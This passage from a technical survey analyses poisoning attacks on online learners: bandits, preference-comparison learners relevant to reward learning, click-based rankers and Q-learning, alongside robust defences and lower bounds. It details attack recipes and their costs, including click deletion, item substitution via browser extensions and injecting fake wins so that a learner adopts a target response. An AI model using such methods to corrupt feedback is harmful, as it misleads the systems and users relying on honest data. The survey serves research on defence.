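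A learner can also defend itself by checking some of its feedback against a trusted source. For ordinary bandits, *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* proves that order $\ln T$ checks restore regret of order $\ln T$, however much the attacker corrupts, and that no learner can achieve this with a lower order of checks. The learner needs no advance estimate of the attacker's budget. The paper does not extend the result to comparisons, where a check would mean getting a second answer about the same pair from someone the attacker cannot reach.

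## Attack theorems for ranked lists and yes-or-no feedback

Search engines and recommendation services also learn from live feedback that an attacker could falsify. In *online learning to rank*, a system shows a user a short ordered list of items, records which ones the user clicks, and uses the clicks to choose and order the next list. A click, like a preference label, is a single bit, which restricts an attacker in ways that do not apply to attacks on numerical rewards.

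### What a single bit prevents

Jun and colleagues' attacker lowers a rival's average by subtracting as much as the calculation requires. With clicks, the attacker can lower the rival's total only by deleting a click that a user made, which subtracts one.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, give two reasons the earlier attack fails on clicks. First, the attacker often needs to remove only a fraction of a click. Removing a whole click is more than necessary, and removing none may leave the rival too strong. Second, the attacker sometimes needs to remove several clicks but can remove only the newest. Suppose a rival has 30 clicks in 100 showings, and the attacker has been holding its click rate at or below 0.30. The target then gets fewer clicks than usual, which lowers the ceiling to 0.27. After its next showing, the rival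 may have at most 27 clicks in 101, so the attacker would have to remove at least three.

Their solution is to keep the old ceiling until the rival's click record can meet the new one. The attacker can always meet the old ceiling, because if a rival has at most $cN$ clicks after $N$ showings, deleting the next click leaves it with at most $cN$ clicks after $N+1$ showings, which is under $c(N+1)$.

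Zuo and colleagues prove that this works against UCB when each arm pays 0 or 1. The attacker chooses a margin $\Delta_0$ by which every rival should trail the target. With high probability, UCB then picks the target among $L$ arms in all but

$$(L-1)\left(1+\frac{3}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T\right)$$

rounds. For ten arms, a million rounds and a margin of 0.2, that is about 1,037 tries per rival and 9,300 in all. Each try offers at most one click to delete, so the cost is also of order $\ln T$.

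A click rate can't fall below zero, so the attacker can create the full margin only if users click on the target more often than $\Delta_0$, a condition the theorem omits. If nobody clicked on the target, deleting every click on its rivals would leave all the arms with a click rate of zero, and UCB would try them about equally often.

Preference labels impose the same limit, because a flip changes a pair's record by only one win.

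### Attacking a whole list

The meaning of a click depends on how people read lists. In the *position-based model*, a user looks at each position with a probability fixed for that position. If they look at an item, they click on it with a probability that depends only on the item. In the *cascade model*, a user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops, so each list yields at most one click.

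When an attacker wants to promote one item, the learner must still fill the other $K-1$ places in the list, so an attacker who deleted the clicks on every other item would have to keep doing so indefinitely. Zuo and colleagues therefore have the attacker pick $K-1$ other items at random to group with the target, and delete clicks only on items outside this group. The learner settles on a list made up of the group, whose clicks the attacker can leave alone.

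The attack cost against PBM-UCB, a ranking algorithm for the position-based model, is of order $(\ln T)/\kappa_K^2$, where $\kappa_K$ is the chance that a user looks at the last position. If that chance is one in five, the bound is 25 times as large as it would be if users always looked there.

Deleting a click is riskier under the cascade model because the learner then counts every item below it as seen and rejected, possibly including the target. To avoid this, the attacker moves the click to the next member of the group further down the list, if there is one. The total corruption needed against CascadeUCB, the algorithm for this model, is again of order $\ln T$. The guarantee on how often the target appears is looser, because the learner may show an item many times without any data on whether users looked at it. The bound on rounds without the target grows as $1/p^*$, where $p^*$ is the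 product of the $K-1$ highest click rates. With lists of ten items and the nine highest click rates all equal to 0.5, $1/p^*$ is 512.

Zuo and colleagues also describe an attack that works on any ranking algorithm that makes only order $\ln T$ mistakes. It randomly deletes clicks on outside items, often enough to bring each item's click rate below the group's. If users click on an outside item 60% of the time and on the weakest member of the group 30% of the time, deleting half the outside item's clicks would make the rates equal, so the attacker deletes more than half to allow for estimation error. The number of deleted clicks is still of order $\ln T$, but with a larger constant.

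The experiments compared the tailored attack on PBM-UCB with two cruder ones over 100,000 rounds, using 16 artificial items and then 100 films from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. Deleting clicks on everything but the target failed, even though the number of deletions grew in proportion to $T$. Deleting every click outside the group promoted the target about as well as the tailored attack, but the tailored attack deleted 50% fewer clicks on the artificial items and 40% fewer on the films. This saving came from tracking the running records, and it was much smaller than the gain from choosing companions.

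### When the attacker doesn't know how users click

An attacker who deletes clicks needs some idea of how users read lists, or the altered clicks will mislead the learner in unintended ways. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* by changing the list instead of the clicks.

The attacker first adds $2K-1$ items to the catalogue, all less attractive than any genuine item. $K-1$ of them serve as the target's companions and $K$ as stand-ins. Whenever the system selects an item other than the target and its companions, the attacker shows the user a stand-in instead, for instance through a malicious browser extension. The system then credits the user's response to the item it had selected. Because the feedback comes from users' real click behaviour, the attacker doesn't need to know how they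 click.

This attack works on any "no-regret" ranker, here meaning one that shows the single best list in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It puts the target at the top in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the total corruption it needs is also a vanishing share of $T$. The theorem gives no general rate for that corruption, because the amount depends on how quickly the particular ranker learns.

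Cascade rankers fall outside that definition because every ordering of the best $K$ items attracts the same expected number of clicks. A separate theorem covers CascadeUCB1 with a bound of order $\ln T$, but its constants are large. The experiments used 50 items, lists of five and 100,000 rounds. In that setting, the bound would allow about 217,000 rounds without the target on top, more than the whole run, even if the target were more attractive than every planted item by 0.5. The attack still succeeded in simulation, over ten runs per setting.

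The equivalent in preference learning would be to show a labeller a different response from the one the system records. The labels would be honest, so checking labellers for dishonesty would not reveal the attack.

Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues also give an attack called attack-then-quit, which falsifies clicks to mislead two rankers that make lasting decisions about order. BatchRank splits items into better and worse groups once it has enough clicks, and TopRank records that one item beats another and builds its lists accordingly. For an opening period, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else, then stops. Against BatchRank, this period lasts $16L\ln T$ rounds, or about 9,200 for $L = 50$ items and $T = 100{,}000$ rounds. In simulation, the target then stayed on top for almost the whole run.

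UCB-style rankers resist this attack because they keep revising their estimates, so honest clicks can undo the damage. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) presents an attack that overcomes this resistance. The attacker first reports no clicks on any item until every item's optimistic estimate falls below a threshold set lower than the click rates of the target and its companions. The attacker then reports clicks on the target and each companion in turn, raising their estimates back above the threshold, and stops. Honest clicks keep these estimates above the threshold, while the other items stay below it and the system no longer shows them.

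These attackers see the lists but not other users' clicks, and they fix their schedule in advance. In a 500,000-round test with ten MovieLens films and lists of three, the attack on CascadeUCB1 took 11,265 rounds (2.3%). Attack-then-quit with the same budget did not produce regret proportional to $T$. Both attacks assume that the attackers supply all the feedback during the opening period, which a few hostile accounts mixed in with honest users could not do.

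### Adding fake records

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who cannot alter genuine feedback but can add fake records at chosen times, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the permitted range, such as one to five stars. The learner treats each record as an ordinary round and updates the arm's average and count. The attacker can add records for any arm, not only the one the learner just tried.

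The attack on UCB exploits its exploration bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/N}$, where $t$ is the current round and $N$ is the number of records for the option being scored. The attacker pushes a rival's average at least $3\sigma\delta_0$ below a cautious estimate of the target's, where $\delta_0$ is a margin the attacker chooses. The rival's bonus is too small to close that gap until about round $e^{N\delta_0^2}$, so UCB won't choose the rival over the target before then. Once the rival has $N=\ln T/\delta_0^2$ records, that round is past the end of a run of $T$ rounds.

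The attacker therefore waits until the rival has that many records and then adds

$$n = N\,\frac{\hat\mu-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}$$

fake ones at the lowest permitted reward $r_{\min}$. Here $\hat\mu$ is the rival's average and $\ell$ is the level it has to reach. For a million rounds and $\delta_0=0.2$, $N$ is 346. If the rival's average is 0.7, the level is 0.1 and the lowest reward is 0, the attacker needs 2,076 fake records. An attacker able to delete genuine clicks would need about 208. Adding records costs more because the genuine ones stay in the average.

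A sudden burst of bad reviews might trigger an alarm, so Zeng and colleagues also analyse an attacker who adds at most $f$ records per arm at a time and then waits, but not long enough for the rival to become competitive again. Both versions of the attack need order $\ln T$ records. A more general theorem covers Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and any other algorithm that rarely tries an arm while its average trails. The number of fake records needed then depends on how often the algorithm tries such an arm. Honest feedback that the algorithm did not request dilutes the fake records, and if it grows in proportion to $T$, the number of fake records may have to as well.

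The formal guarantee for UCB requires the target's true average reward to exceed the lowest permitted reward by a wide margin. With the experiment's settings, the average would have to be at least 5.7, but no reward in the experiment exceeds 1. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough, and the attacker can check it against the current estimates when injecting. Even this condition requires the target's average to be above 0.3 with these settings.

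Their experiment used ten films with yes-or-no ratings, the least popular as the target, and up to a million rounds, with 20 runs at each length. At a million rounds, both versions made UCB choose the target 99.68% of the time. Nearly all of the other rounds were spent waiting for 346 records on each of the nine other films. A control that added the same number of fake records per film at random times achieved 0.02%, probably because many of them arrived after the popular films had built up long genuine histories. The control doesn't test how well a fixed schedule of early injections would have done.

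### From clicks to comparisons

Several parts of the attack are easier with preference labels than with clicks, because each label compares two items. The ceiling a rival must stay under is always one half, whereas with clicks it moves with the target's own click rate. The problem that led Zuo and colleagues to keep old ceilings therefore does not arise, and Lyu and colleagues' attacker can fix a win rate in advance. Flipping a label also raises the target, so an attacker can make the learner adopt even a response that would lose every honest comparison.

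Adding fake records instead of flipping labels is also less of a disadvantage with pairs than with clicks. If a target has lost 70 of 100 comparisons with a rival, an attacker can give it a majority with 21 flips or 41 invented wins. The ratio of fake records to flips stays near two for pairs, whereas for clicks it was ten in the example above and rises as the target's click rate falls.

Zeng and colleagues' argument about the exploration bonus also applies to RUCB. Suppose that, before a million-round run with ten arms and $\alpha=1$, an attacker inserts 56 fake wins for the target over each rival. Every rival then has a recorded win rate of zero against the target and a bonus of at most $\sqrt{\ln(10^6)/56}\approx 0.497$. Its optimistic estimate stays below one half, so RUCB compares the target with itself in every round. The attack takes 504 fake records, fewer than the flips in any of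 the live attacks calculated earlier, and the attacker doesn't need to observe the run. It works only if the system accepts records about pairs it never chose to compare and starts with no honest records.

The attack on unknown ranking algorithms also has a counterpart in Lyu and colleagues' coin-tossing attacker, which makes the target the Condorcet winner of an equivalent honest problem. The attacker alters only comparisons between the target and a rival, and each of these adds one to the regret in that problem. The expected number of flips therefore cannot exceed the algorithm's guaranteed regret, whichever algorithm it is.

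The use of companions is harder to transfer to pairwise comparisons. In a ranked list, the target and its companions can all collect honest clicks, but when two different responses are compared, one must lose. A proof for systems that always compare two different responses would have to treat the target as a class of responses and count comparisons between classes. None of the ranking theorems does this, because their proofs use a separate record for each item.

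## How much corruption a robust learner can absorb

The attacks on UCB and RUCB succeed because those algorithms take their records at face value and soon stop trying an option that looks bad. Other algorithms allow for false answers from the start. Their guarantees usually take the form

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \text{clean term} + \text{price per flip}\times C,$$

where the clean term is what the learner might lose with no attacker present and $C$ is the corruption budget.

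Early guarantees were weaker. For ordinary bandits with $K$ arms, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) gave a regret bound of order $CK^2\ln T$, in which the corruption multiplies the clean regret. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) reduced the bound to order $K\ln T + KC$. With ten arms, a million rounds and 100 units of corruption, the first bound is about 138,000 and the second about 1,140, ignoring constants.

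### Every learner pays something

No algorithm can bring the regret caused by corruption much below $C$. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) prove this with two arms in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*. Suppose arm 1 truly beats arm 2 in 60% of comparisons. If the attacker reverses a random third of arm 1's wins, arm 1 wins only 40% of the recorded comparisons. The learner cannot distinguish these data from uncorrupted data in which arm 2 truly wins 60% of comparisons.

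The attack uses 0.2 flips per round, so a budget of 200 lasts 1,000 rounds. Any arm the learner puts in either slot is wrong in one of the two problems and adds 0.1 to the regret there. The regrets in the two problems therefore add up to 0.2 per round, or 200 over the whole attack, which equals the budget. A learner with almost no regret in the honest problem must have a regret of almost 200 in the corrupted one.

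This attacker never looks at the learner's choices. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* shows a similar result for ordinary bandits: a learner whose regret is optimal without corruption must incur regret proportional to $C$ under attack, even if it knows $C$.

### Keeping every option in play

Agarwal and colleagues assume that in each round, an attacker sees how every possible comparison would turn out and can reverse any of the outcomes. The learner then picks a pair and sees its recorded outcome. Their algorithm, Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR), divides the run into long blocks called epochs.

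1. WIWR keeps a best guess at the Condorcet winner, called the anchor, and compares it in every round with an opponent it draws at random.
2. Opponents that seem to trail further behind come up less often. An arm with twice the estimated gap gets a quarter of the draws.
3. If the opponent leads in its head-to-head record with the anchor, it becomes the new anchor immediately.
4. At the end of each epoch, WIWR estimates every gap again from that epoch's answers alone. The minimum length of an epoch quadruples each time.

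WIWR never drops an arm, so an attacker cannot shut out the best one by flipping a few early answers. Because the draw is random, the attacker cannot know which outcome to falsify. False answers stop affecting the gap estimates once a longer epoch replaces the one they came from.

Leaving out logarithms other than $\ln T$, the regret is of order

$$\frac{K^2 C_1}{\Delta_{\min}} + \sum_{i}\frac{K^2}{\Delta_i^2} + \sum_{i}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i},$$

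where the sums run over the arms other than the Condorcet winner. As before, $\Delta_i$ is the winner's margin above one half over arm $i$, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest such margin. $C_1$ counts only the falsified comparisons that involve the winner, so false answers about two inferior arms cost nothing in this bound. WIWR doesn't need to know $C_1$.

The penalty per flip is high. With ten arms and a smallest margin of 0.1, $K^2/\Delta_{\min}$ is 1,000. The first epoch is also long. With ten arms, a million rounds and a failure probability of 1%, the constants in the pseudo-code make it about 1.4 million rounds, so WIWR would draw opponents uniformly for the whole run and never use its gap estimates.

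### Turning one comparison into two bandit problems

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, removed most of that price by a simpler route. They run two copies of an algorithm for ordinary bandits, and each copy picks one of the two arms. The copy whose arm loses the comparison records a loss of 1, and the other records 0. Exactly one arm loses each time, which is why the regrets fit together neatly:

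$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_T^{\text{left}} + R_T^{\text{right}}\big].$$

Each copy faces an opponent that keeps changing as the other copy learns, so algorithms that assume fixed reward distributions are unsuitable. Saha and Gaillard use a "best of both worlds" algorithm, which handles arbitrary losses and performs better when the environment is stable. The resulting learner, Versatile-DB, has regret of at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ for any sequence of preferences. When the preferences are fixed and a Condorcet winner exists, its regret grows only as $\ln T$.

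Corrupted labels add $2C$ to the fixed-preference bound. One $C$ covers the difference between the true regret and the regret measured on the recorded answers, and the other appears when the proof converts back. With ten arms, a million rounds and margins of 0.1 throughout, the bound is about 6,130 + $2C$. The largest possible regret is 100,000, since Saha and Gaillard count half the sum of the two arms' shortfalls. They note that WIWR's bound is sublinear only if $C$ is small relative to $\Delta_{\min}T/K^2$, which is 1,000 in this example. Versatile-DB's bound is sublinear whenever $C/T$ tends to zero.

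Their budget differs from the attack cost because it counts false outcomes for every pair that includes the winner, even pairs the learner didn't ask about. With ten arms, a single round can add nine to the budget.

The $4\sqrt{KT}$ bound also protects less than it seems to, because it measures regret against the preferences behind the recorded answers. If an attacker falsified every label in favour of a target, the learner would satisfy the bound by adopting the target.

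Saha and Gaillard tested Versatile-DB on ten arms with 20% and then 40% of the labels flipped at random, averaging over 20 runs. Every algorithm got much worse as the flips increased, and Versatile-DB had the lowest regret. Random flips at these rates shrink the margins to 60% and 20% of their true size but leave the order of the arms unchanged. The tests therefore measure resistance to random noise. An attacker who chose which 20% of the labels to flip could have reversed any comparison with a true win rate below 70%.

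### Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons

Di and colleagues consider the stronger post-action attacker. In their contextual setting, an option's reward is a weighted sum of its $d$ features, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), limits how far any one label can move the estimated weights.

Let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the two options' features in round $i$, $o_i$ the recorded answer, and $w_i$ the weight the learner gives that answer. Each round goes as follows.

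1. The learner computes a matrix $\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \kappa\sum_{i<t} w_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, which measures how much evidence it has about each direction in the feature space. Here $\lambda$ is a small constant and $\kappa$ is the minimum slope of the preference curve.
2. It estimates the reward weights $\theta_t$ by solving
$$\lambda\theta + \sum_{i<t} w_i\big(\sigma(\phi_i^\top\theta) - o_i\big)\phi_i = 0.$$
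With every $w_i$ equal to 1, this would be a standard fit of the preference model.
3. For each pair, it adds the estimated rewards of the two options to a bonus of $\beta\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$, where $\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi}$. This quantity is large when past comparisons reveal little about how the two options differ. The learner shows the pair with the highest total.
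4. It receives the answer, which the attacker may have flipped, and gives it the weight
$$w_t = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\lVert\phi_t\rVert_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}}\right\}.$$

A label about an unfamiliar kind of difference would normally change the estimate a lot. Step 4 reduces its weight in proportion, so one false label adds at most $\alpha$ to the estimation error, and $C$ false labels add at most $\alpha C$. Di and colleagues set $\alpha = \sqrt d/(C\sqrt\kappa)$, which makes this bound $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$ for any $C$. That is no larger in order than the error that randomness in honest labels causes.

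The learner cannot tell which labels are corrupted, so it gives less weight to uncorrupted ones too. Suppose there are five features, a budget of 45 flips, $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 1/57$. The first label comparing two options that differ by 0.89 in a single feature gets a weight of about 0.21. The learner needs roughly 640 such comparisons before it gives one full weight. Tolerating more flips requires a smaller $\alpha$, which slows learning.

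With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa} + \frac{dC}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms. The $dC/\kappa$ term comes from the rounds with reduced weights.

### Why a flip can cost so much

For the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model, $1/\kappa$ can be very large. If the vector $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$ and each option's feature vector has length at most 1, two rewards can differ by up to $2B$, and $1/\kappa$ is at least $2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B}$. This is about 57 when $B = 2$ and about 22,000 when $B = 5$.

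This factor reflects a real weakness. When the reward gap is 4, honest labellers choose the better option 98.2% of the time, so an honest label pulls on the fit with a strength of only $1-\sigma(4)\approx 0.018$. A flipped label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.982, so it takes about 55 honest labels to cancel one flipped label.

Di and colleagues' second algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates the slope at each comparison instead of using the minimum slope everywhere. Near the best options, the rewards are close and the curve is steep, so the learner can use the steeper slope. The clean term becomes $\tilde O(dB^{1.5}\sqrt T)$ with no $\kappa$, but the corruption term is still of order $dBC/\kappa$. A post-action attacker can wait for a comparison where the curve is flat and flip the label there.

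| Learner | Corruption term | Attacker it covers | Must know a limit on $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIWR | order $K^2C/\Delta_{\min}$ | Acts before the pair is chosen | No |
| Versatile-DB | $2C$ | Acts before the pair is chosen | No |
| RCDB | order $dC/\kappa$ | Post-action | Yes |
| RCDB-S | order $dBC/\kappa$ | Post-action | Yes |

### An attacker who waits for the best option

Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can in general improve on a regret of $(d\sqrt T + dC)/\kappa$ beyond logarithmic factors. The $dC$ term comes from an attacker who corrupts no labels until the learner compares the one option that matters.

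There are $d$ options, one with a reward of 1/4 and the rest with a reward of 0. The curve relating reward difference to win probability is a straight line, so the best option beats any other 75% of the time, and comparisons between the others are coin tosses. The attacker knows which option is best. When the learner compares it with another, the attacker replaces the answer with a coin toss, and stops after doing so $C$ times. Until then, every answer the learner sees is a coin toss, so it cannot tell which option is best.

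Suppose there are 20 options and the attacker has a budget of 100. In 500 rounds, the learner fills 1,000 slots, so at most ten options can have appeared 100 times. The best option may be one of the others, in which case the learner has no information after 500 rounds and has lost at least 225, more than twice the budget. In general, the attack hides the best option for $dC/4$ rounds, and the loss is of order $dC$. The proof gets the factor $1/\kappa$ by flattening the curve and enlarging the rewards to match.

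The attacker gains the extra factor of $d$ by watching the learner and using its budget only in the few rounds when the best option appears. AA-RUCB, the robust version of RUCB, is subject to the same limit. Its corruption term is $A\sqrt{\ln T}$, but its guarantee takes effect only once $T$ is so large that $\sqrt{\ln T}$ exceeds $K^2$ if $\alpha = 1$.

The bound also shows how far the theory is from applying to language models. For a reward model with 4,096 features in its last layer, $d\sqrt T$ would exceed $T$ until the system had collected about 17 million labels, even with no attacker and $\kappa = 1$. Di and colleagues leave to future work rewards that aren't linear in known features, such as those from neural networks.

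### Four attacks in simulation

Di and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds with five features and 32 options. The attacker could flip 45 labels (2.25%), which is the square root of 2,000 rounded up. They tried four attacks and averaged each result over ten runs.

- In the greedy attack, the attacker flips the first 45 labels.
- In the random attack, the attacker flips each label with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
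- In the attack they call adversarial, the attacker knows the true preferences and flips only answers that favoured the likelier winner. No flip goes to waste on a label that was already wrong by chance.
- In the misleading attack, the attacker picks an inferior option and makes it win every comparison it appears in until the budget runs out.

They class the first two attacks as weak because the attacker ignores what the learner chose, and the other two as strong. RCDB had the lowest regret under all four. The adversarial attack raised regret considerably because the learner saw only wrong answers at the beginning. Among the three standard algorithms they compared with RCDB, CoLSTIM did best against the weak attacks but was the most vulnerable to the misleading attack. CoLSTIM compares the option it rates best with that option's strongest apparent rival, so an option that keeps winning soon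 becomes one of the two.

A second test used the greedy attack with budgets from 20 to 200 flips, or 1% to 10% of the labels. Regret rose linearly with the budget, as the theorem predicts, and RCDB again had the lowest regret.

Di and colleagues tuned the other algorithms' settings separately for each attack but set RCDB's from $C$ alone, which favored the other algorithms. However, RCDB was given the exact budget, which a real defender wouldn't know. The most informative comparison is with MaxPairUCB, which chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB but gives every label full weight. RCDB outperformed it, which supports Di and colleagues' view that the weights provide the protection.

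These tests do not check the theorem, because the regret bound for this setting is about 3 million with the proof's constants and a failure probability of 1%, while a learner can lose at most 16,000 in 2,000 rounds. The clean term alone would stay above the maximum possible loss for more than ten million rounds. The attacks are also milder than the one in the lower bound, because none of them limits its flips to the rounds in which the best option appears.

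### What the defender must know about the budget

RCDB needs a value for $C$ to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the true budget is unknown, the designer picks a tolerance $\bar C$ instead. As long as the attacker flips no more than $\bar C$ labels, the regret is of order $(d\sqrt T + d\bar C)/\kappa$. The $d\bar C/\kappa$ term remains even if no labels are flipped.

If the attacker's total corruption $C$ exceeds $\bar C$, the level the learner was designed for, the only remaining guarantee is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than $T$. False labels can then push the estimate off by up to $C/\bar C$ times the amount the designer allowed for, so the proof no longer ensures that the true weights lie within the learner's margin of error. The learner does not necessarily fail as soon as the attacker passes $\bar C$.

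A natural choice is $\bar C = \sqrt T$, which at most doubles the bound's order-of-magnitude estimate when no labels are corrupted. This covers 1,000 flips in a million rounds, or 0.1% of the labels, but only 0.01% in 100 million rounds. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner with near-optimal regret on uncorrupted labels cannot also guarantee sublinear regret against an attacker who sees its choices before corrupting the labels, once the attacker's budget is well above $\sqrt T$.

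Algorithms that don't need to know the budget also have drawbacks. Di and colleagues note that a standard method for converting a known-budget algorithm into an unknown-budget one works only against attackers who choose their corruption before the learner chooses its options. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyses another approach, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, which compares its current option with a slightly altered one and moves towards the winner. A setting $\alpha$ of at most 1/4 determines how far the altered option lies from the current one. For some preferences, the algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is at least of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ even when no labels are corrupted. In a million rounds that is at least about 31,600, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$.

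### How this fits with logarithmic attacks

Lyu and colleagues' attacker controls RUCB with a number of flips that grows as $\ln T$. Agarwal and colleagues report that RUCB and similar algorithms can suffer linear regret from corruption of order $\ln T/\Delta_{\min}$. Versatile-DB, by contrast, has regret of order $\ln T$ when the corruption $C$ is of order $\ln T$. The results differ partly because the attack theorems apply to particular algorithms, and a defender can use a different one.

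Whether the $2C$ guarantee holds depends on when the attacker acts. The coin-tossing attacker's labels look like honest data, so the attack works on any algorithm that learns well from honest data, including Versatile-DB. Suppose the attacker forces a 75% win rate for the target over each of nine rivals in a million rounds. Versatile-DB's bound for honest data then implies that it puts a rival in at most about 20,000 of the two million slots, so the attacker needs fewer than 20,000 flips. In 100 million rounds, the limit on slots rises only to about 25,000. The $2C$ guarantee therefore cannot hold against an attacker who acts after the learner chooses. It still holds against one who acts before, because that attacker would have to falsify the target's comparisons with all nine rivals in every round.

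The same reasoning limits any defence against a post-action attacker. If the forced win rate stays well above one half, the number of flips the attacker needs to install a target is at most of the order of the learner's regret on honest data. A learner that withstands $C$ flips must therefore have regret of at least order $C$ in some honest problem. RCDB meets this condition by continuing to explore options that a more efficient learner would have abandoned, which is why $\bar C$ appears in its bound even without an attack.

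### What "robust" leaves open

A bound that is linear in $C$ protects the learner only while $C$ is a small share of $T$. If fake accounts supply a constant 1% of the labels, then $C = 0.01T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. This $C$ exceeds a tolerance of $\sqrt T$ after 10,000 rounds. For RCDB with five features and $\kappa = 1/57$, the term $dC/\kappa$ exceeds $T$ once the attacker flips about 0.35% of the labels, even ignoring constant factors.

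No algorithm helps if an attacker can corrupt a large enough share of the labels. When a learner has only two options, an attacker who can see the answers and then flip 5% of the labels can permanently hide any advantage smaller than 55 to 45. More data will not reveal the advantage, because the number of flipped labels grows in proportion to the total.

Regret is also summed over all rounds, and the bound does not restrict which rounds the losses fall in. Suppose there are five features and a million rounds, with rewards between −1 and 1. The clean term $d\sqrt T$ is then at least 5,000, before constants and $1/\kappa$. If one kind of prompt came up 1,000 times, choosing the worst option every time would add at most 4,000 to the regret. A learner could therefore satisfy the bound while giving the attacker's preferred answer to every prompt of that kind.

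## Adaptive and fixed attackers compared directly

The guarantees for robust learners do not establish how much an attacker gains by watching the learner. Di and colleagues' four simulated attacks come close to a direct test, but they differ in strategy as well as in what the attacker knows. The studies that separate these two factors more cleanly all use numerical rewards, which an attacker can change by any amount up to a limit, whereas a preference label can only be reversed.

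### Steering a Q-learner

Zhang and colleagues attack Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a Q-table of estimated values. After each step it moves the entry for the latest state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ towards the new evidence:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_t+\delta_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\delta_t$ is the amount the attacker adds to the true reward $r_t$, up to a limit $\Delta$ in either direction. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry in the Q-table and sometimes a random one. Both attackers know the environment and the algorithm and see each state and action. The fixed attacker's $\delta_t$ depends only on these, while the adaptive attacker also reads the Q-table.

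The main test problem is a chain of states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the learner to move right in every state except the leftmost, and to move into the wall there.

The fixed attacker computes the honest values $Q^*$ in advance, raises the target actions' values by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers the others' by the same amount. It then computes the rewards that would produce those values and reports these rewards throughout. In the leftmost state of the five-state chain, moving right is worth about 0.139 more than moving left. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shift closes that gap once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.132.

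The adaptive attacker, which Zhang and colleagues call the Fast Adaptive Attack, works as follows.

1. It ranks the states it cares about, starting with the one farthest from the learner's starting point.
2. It finds the shortest route to the first of these states and treats the moves along that route as temporary targets.
3. When the learner makes a move the attacker wants, the attacker raises the reward just enough to put that move at the top of the table. When the learner makes any other move, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put it below the wanted one.
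4. Once the learner prefers the target action in the first state, the attacker steers it to the next one, leaving alone what it has already taught.

The adaptive attacker benefits most from reading the Q-table in steps 2 and 3, when it can make the route to the left end temporarily attractive. The fixed attacker has to wait for the learner to get there by chance.

On the five-state chain, the fixed attack with $\Delta = 0.2$ left the learner off target in 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. The adaptive attack with $\Delta = 1$ took 30 rounds, and a version that Zhang and colleagues improved by automated search took 13. They then varied the chain from 3 to 12 states, with $\Delta = 2$ and 1,000 runs per setting. The time taken by the best fixed attack they found grew exponentially with the chain's length, while the time taken by the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

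### Larger changes and a fast-moving learner

The figures of 9,430 and 30 rounds come from attackers with different limits. The best fixed attacks improved only slightly as $\Delta$ rose, so larger changes do not explain the whole difference. But the adaptive attack lost its advantage as $\Delta$ fell, and at $\Delta = 0.1$ it was no better than the fixed one. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

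The adaptive attacker needs large changes because it tries to reverse a preference in a single update. To raise an entry by some amount, it must add that amount divided by $\alpha$ to the reward. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.9$, so each new reward almost replaces the old estimate, and raising an entry by 0.5 takes a change of about 0.56. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it would take a change of 50. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on the adaptive attack assumes that the limit $\Delta$ never restricts the attack. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot compensate for a low learning rate by making larger changes.

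Watching the learner also does not reduce the smallest reward change that an attack needs to succeed. If every reward is off by at most $\Delta$, the learned values end up within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the honest ones, which is $10\Delta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. An attacker can therefore close a gap of at most $20\Delta$ between two values, and any attack on the five-state chain fails in the long run if $\Delta$ is below about 0.0069.

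### Whether a fixed attack has to be slow

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that fixed attacks "require exponential steps", but their theorem gives only an upper bound on the time the fixed attack takes, which cannot show that the attack is slow. The bound is of order $L^5$, where $L$ is the number of steps the learner may need to try every action in every state, and $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of states.

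The appendix adds a calculation for the chain. It assumes that each episode starts next to the goal and that the learner already follows the target policy, so it moves left only when a random choice sends it there. With 10% random choices between two actions, that happens on 5% of steps. Let $h_k$ be the expected time to get from $k$ places left of the start to $k+1$ places left. Then

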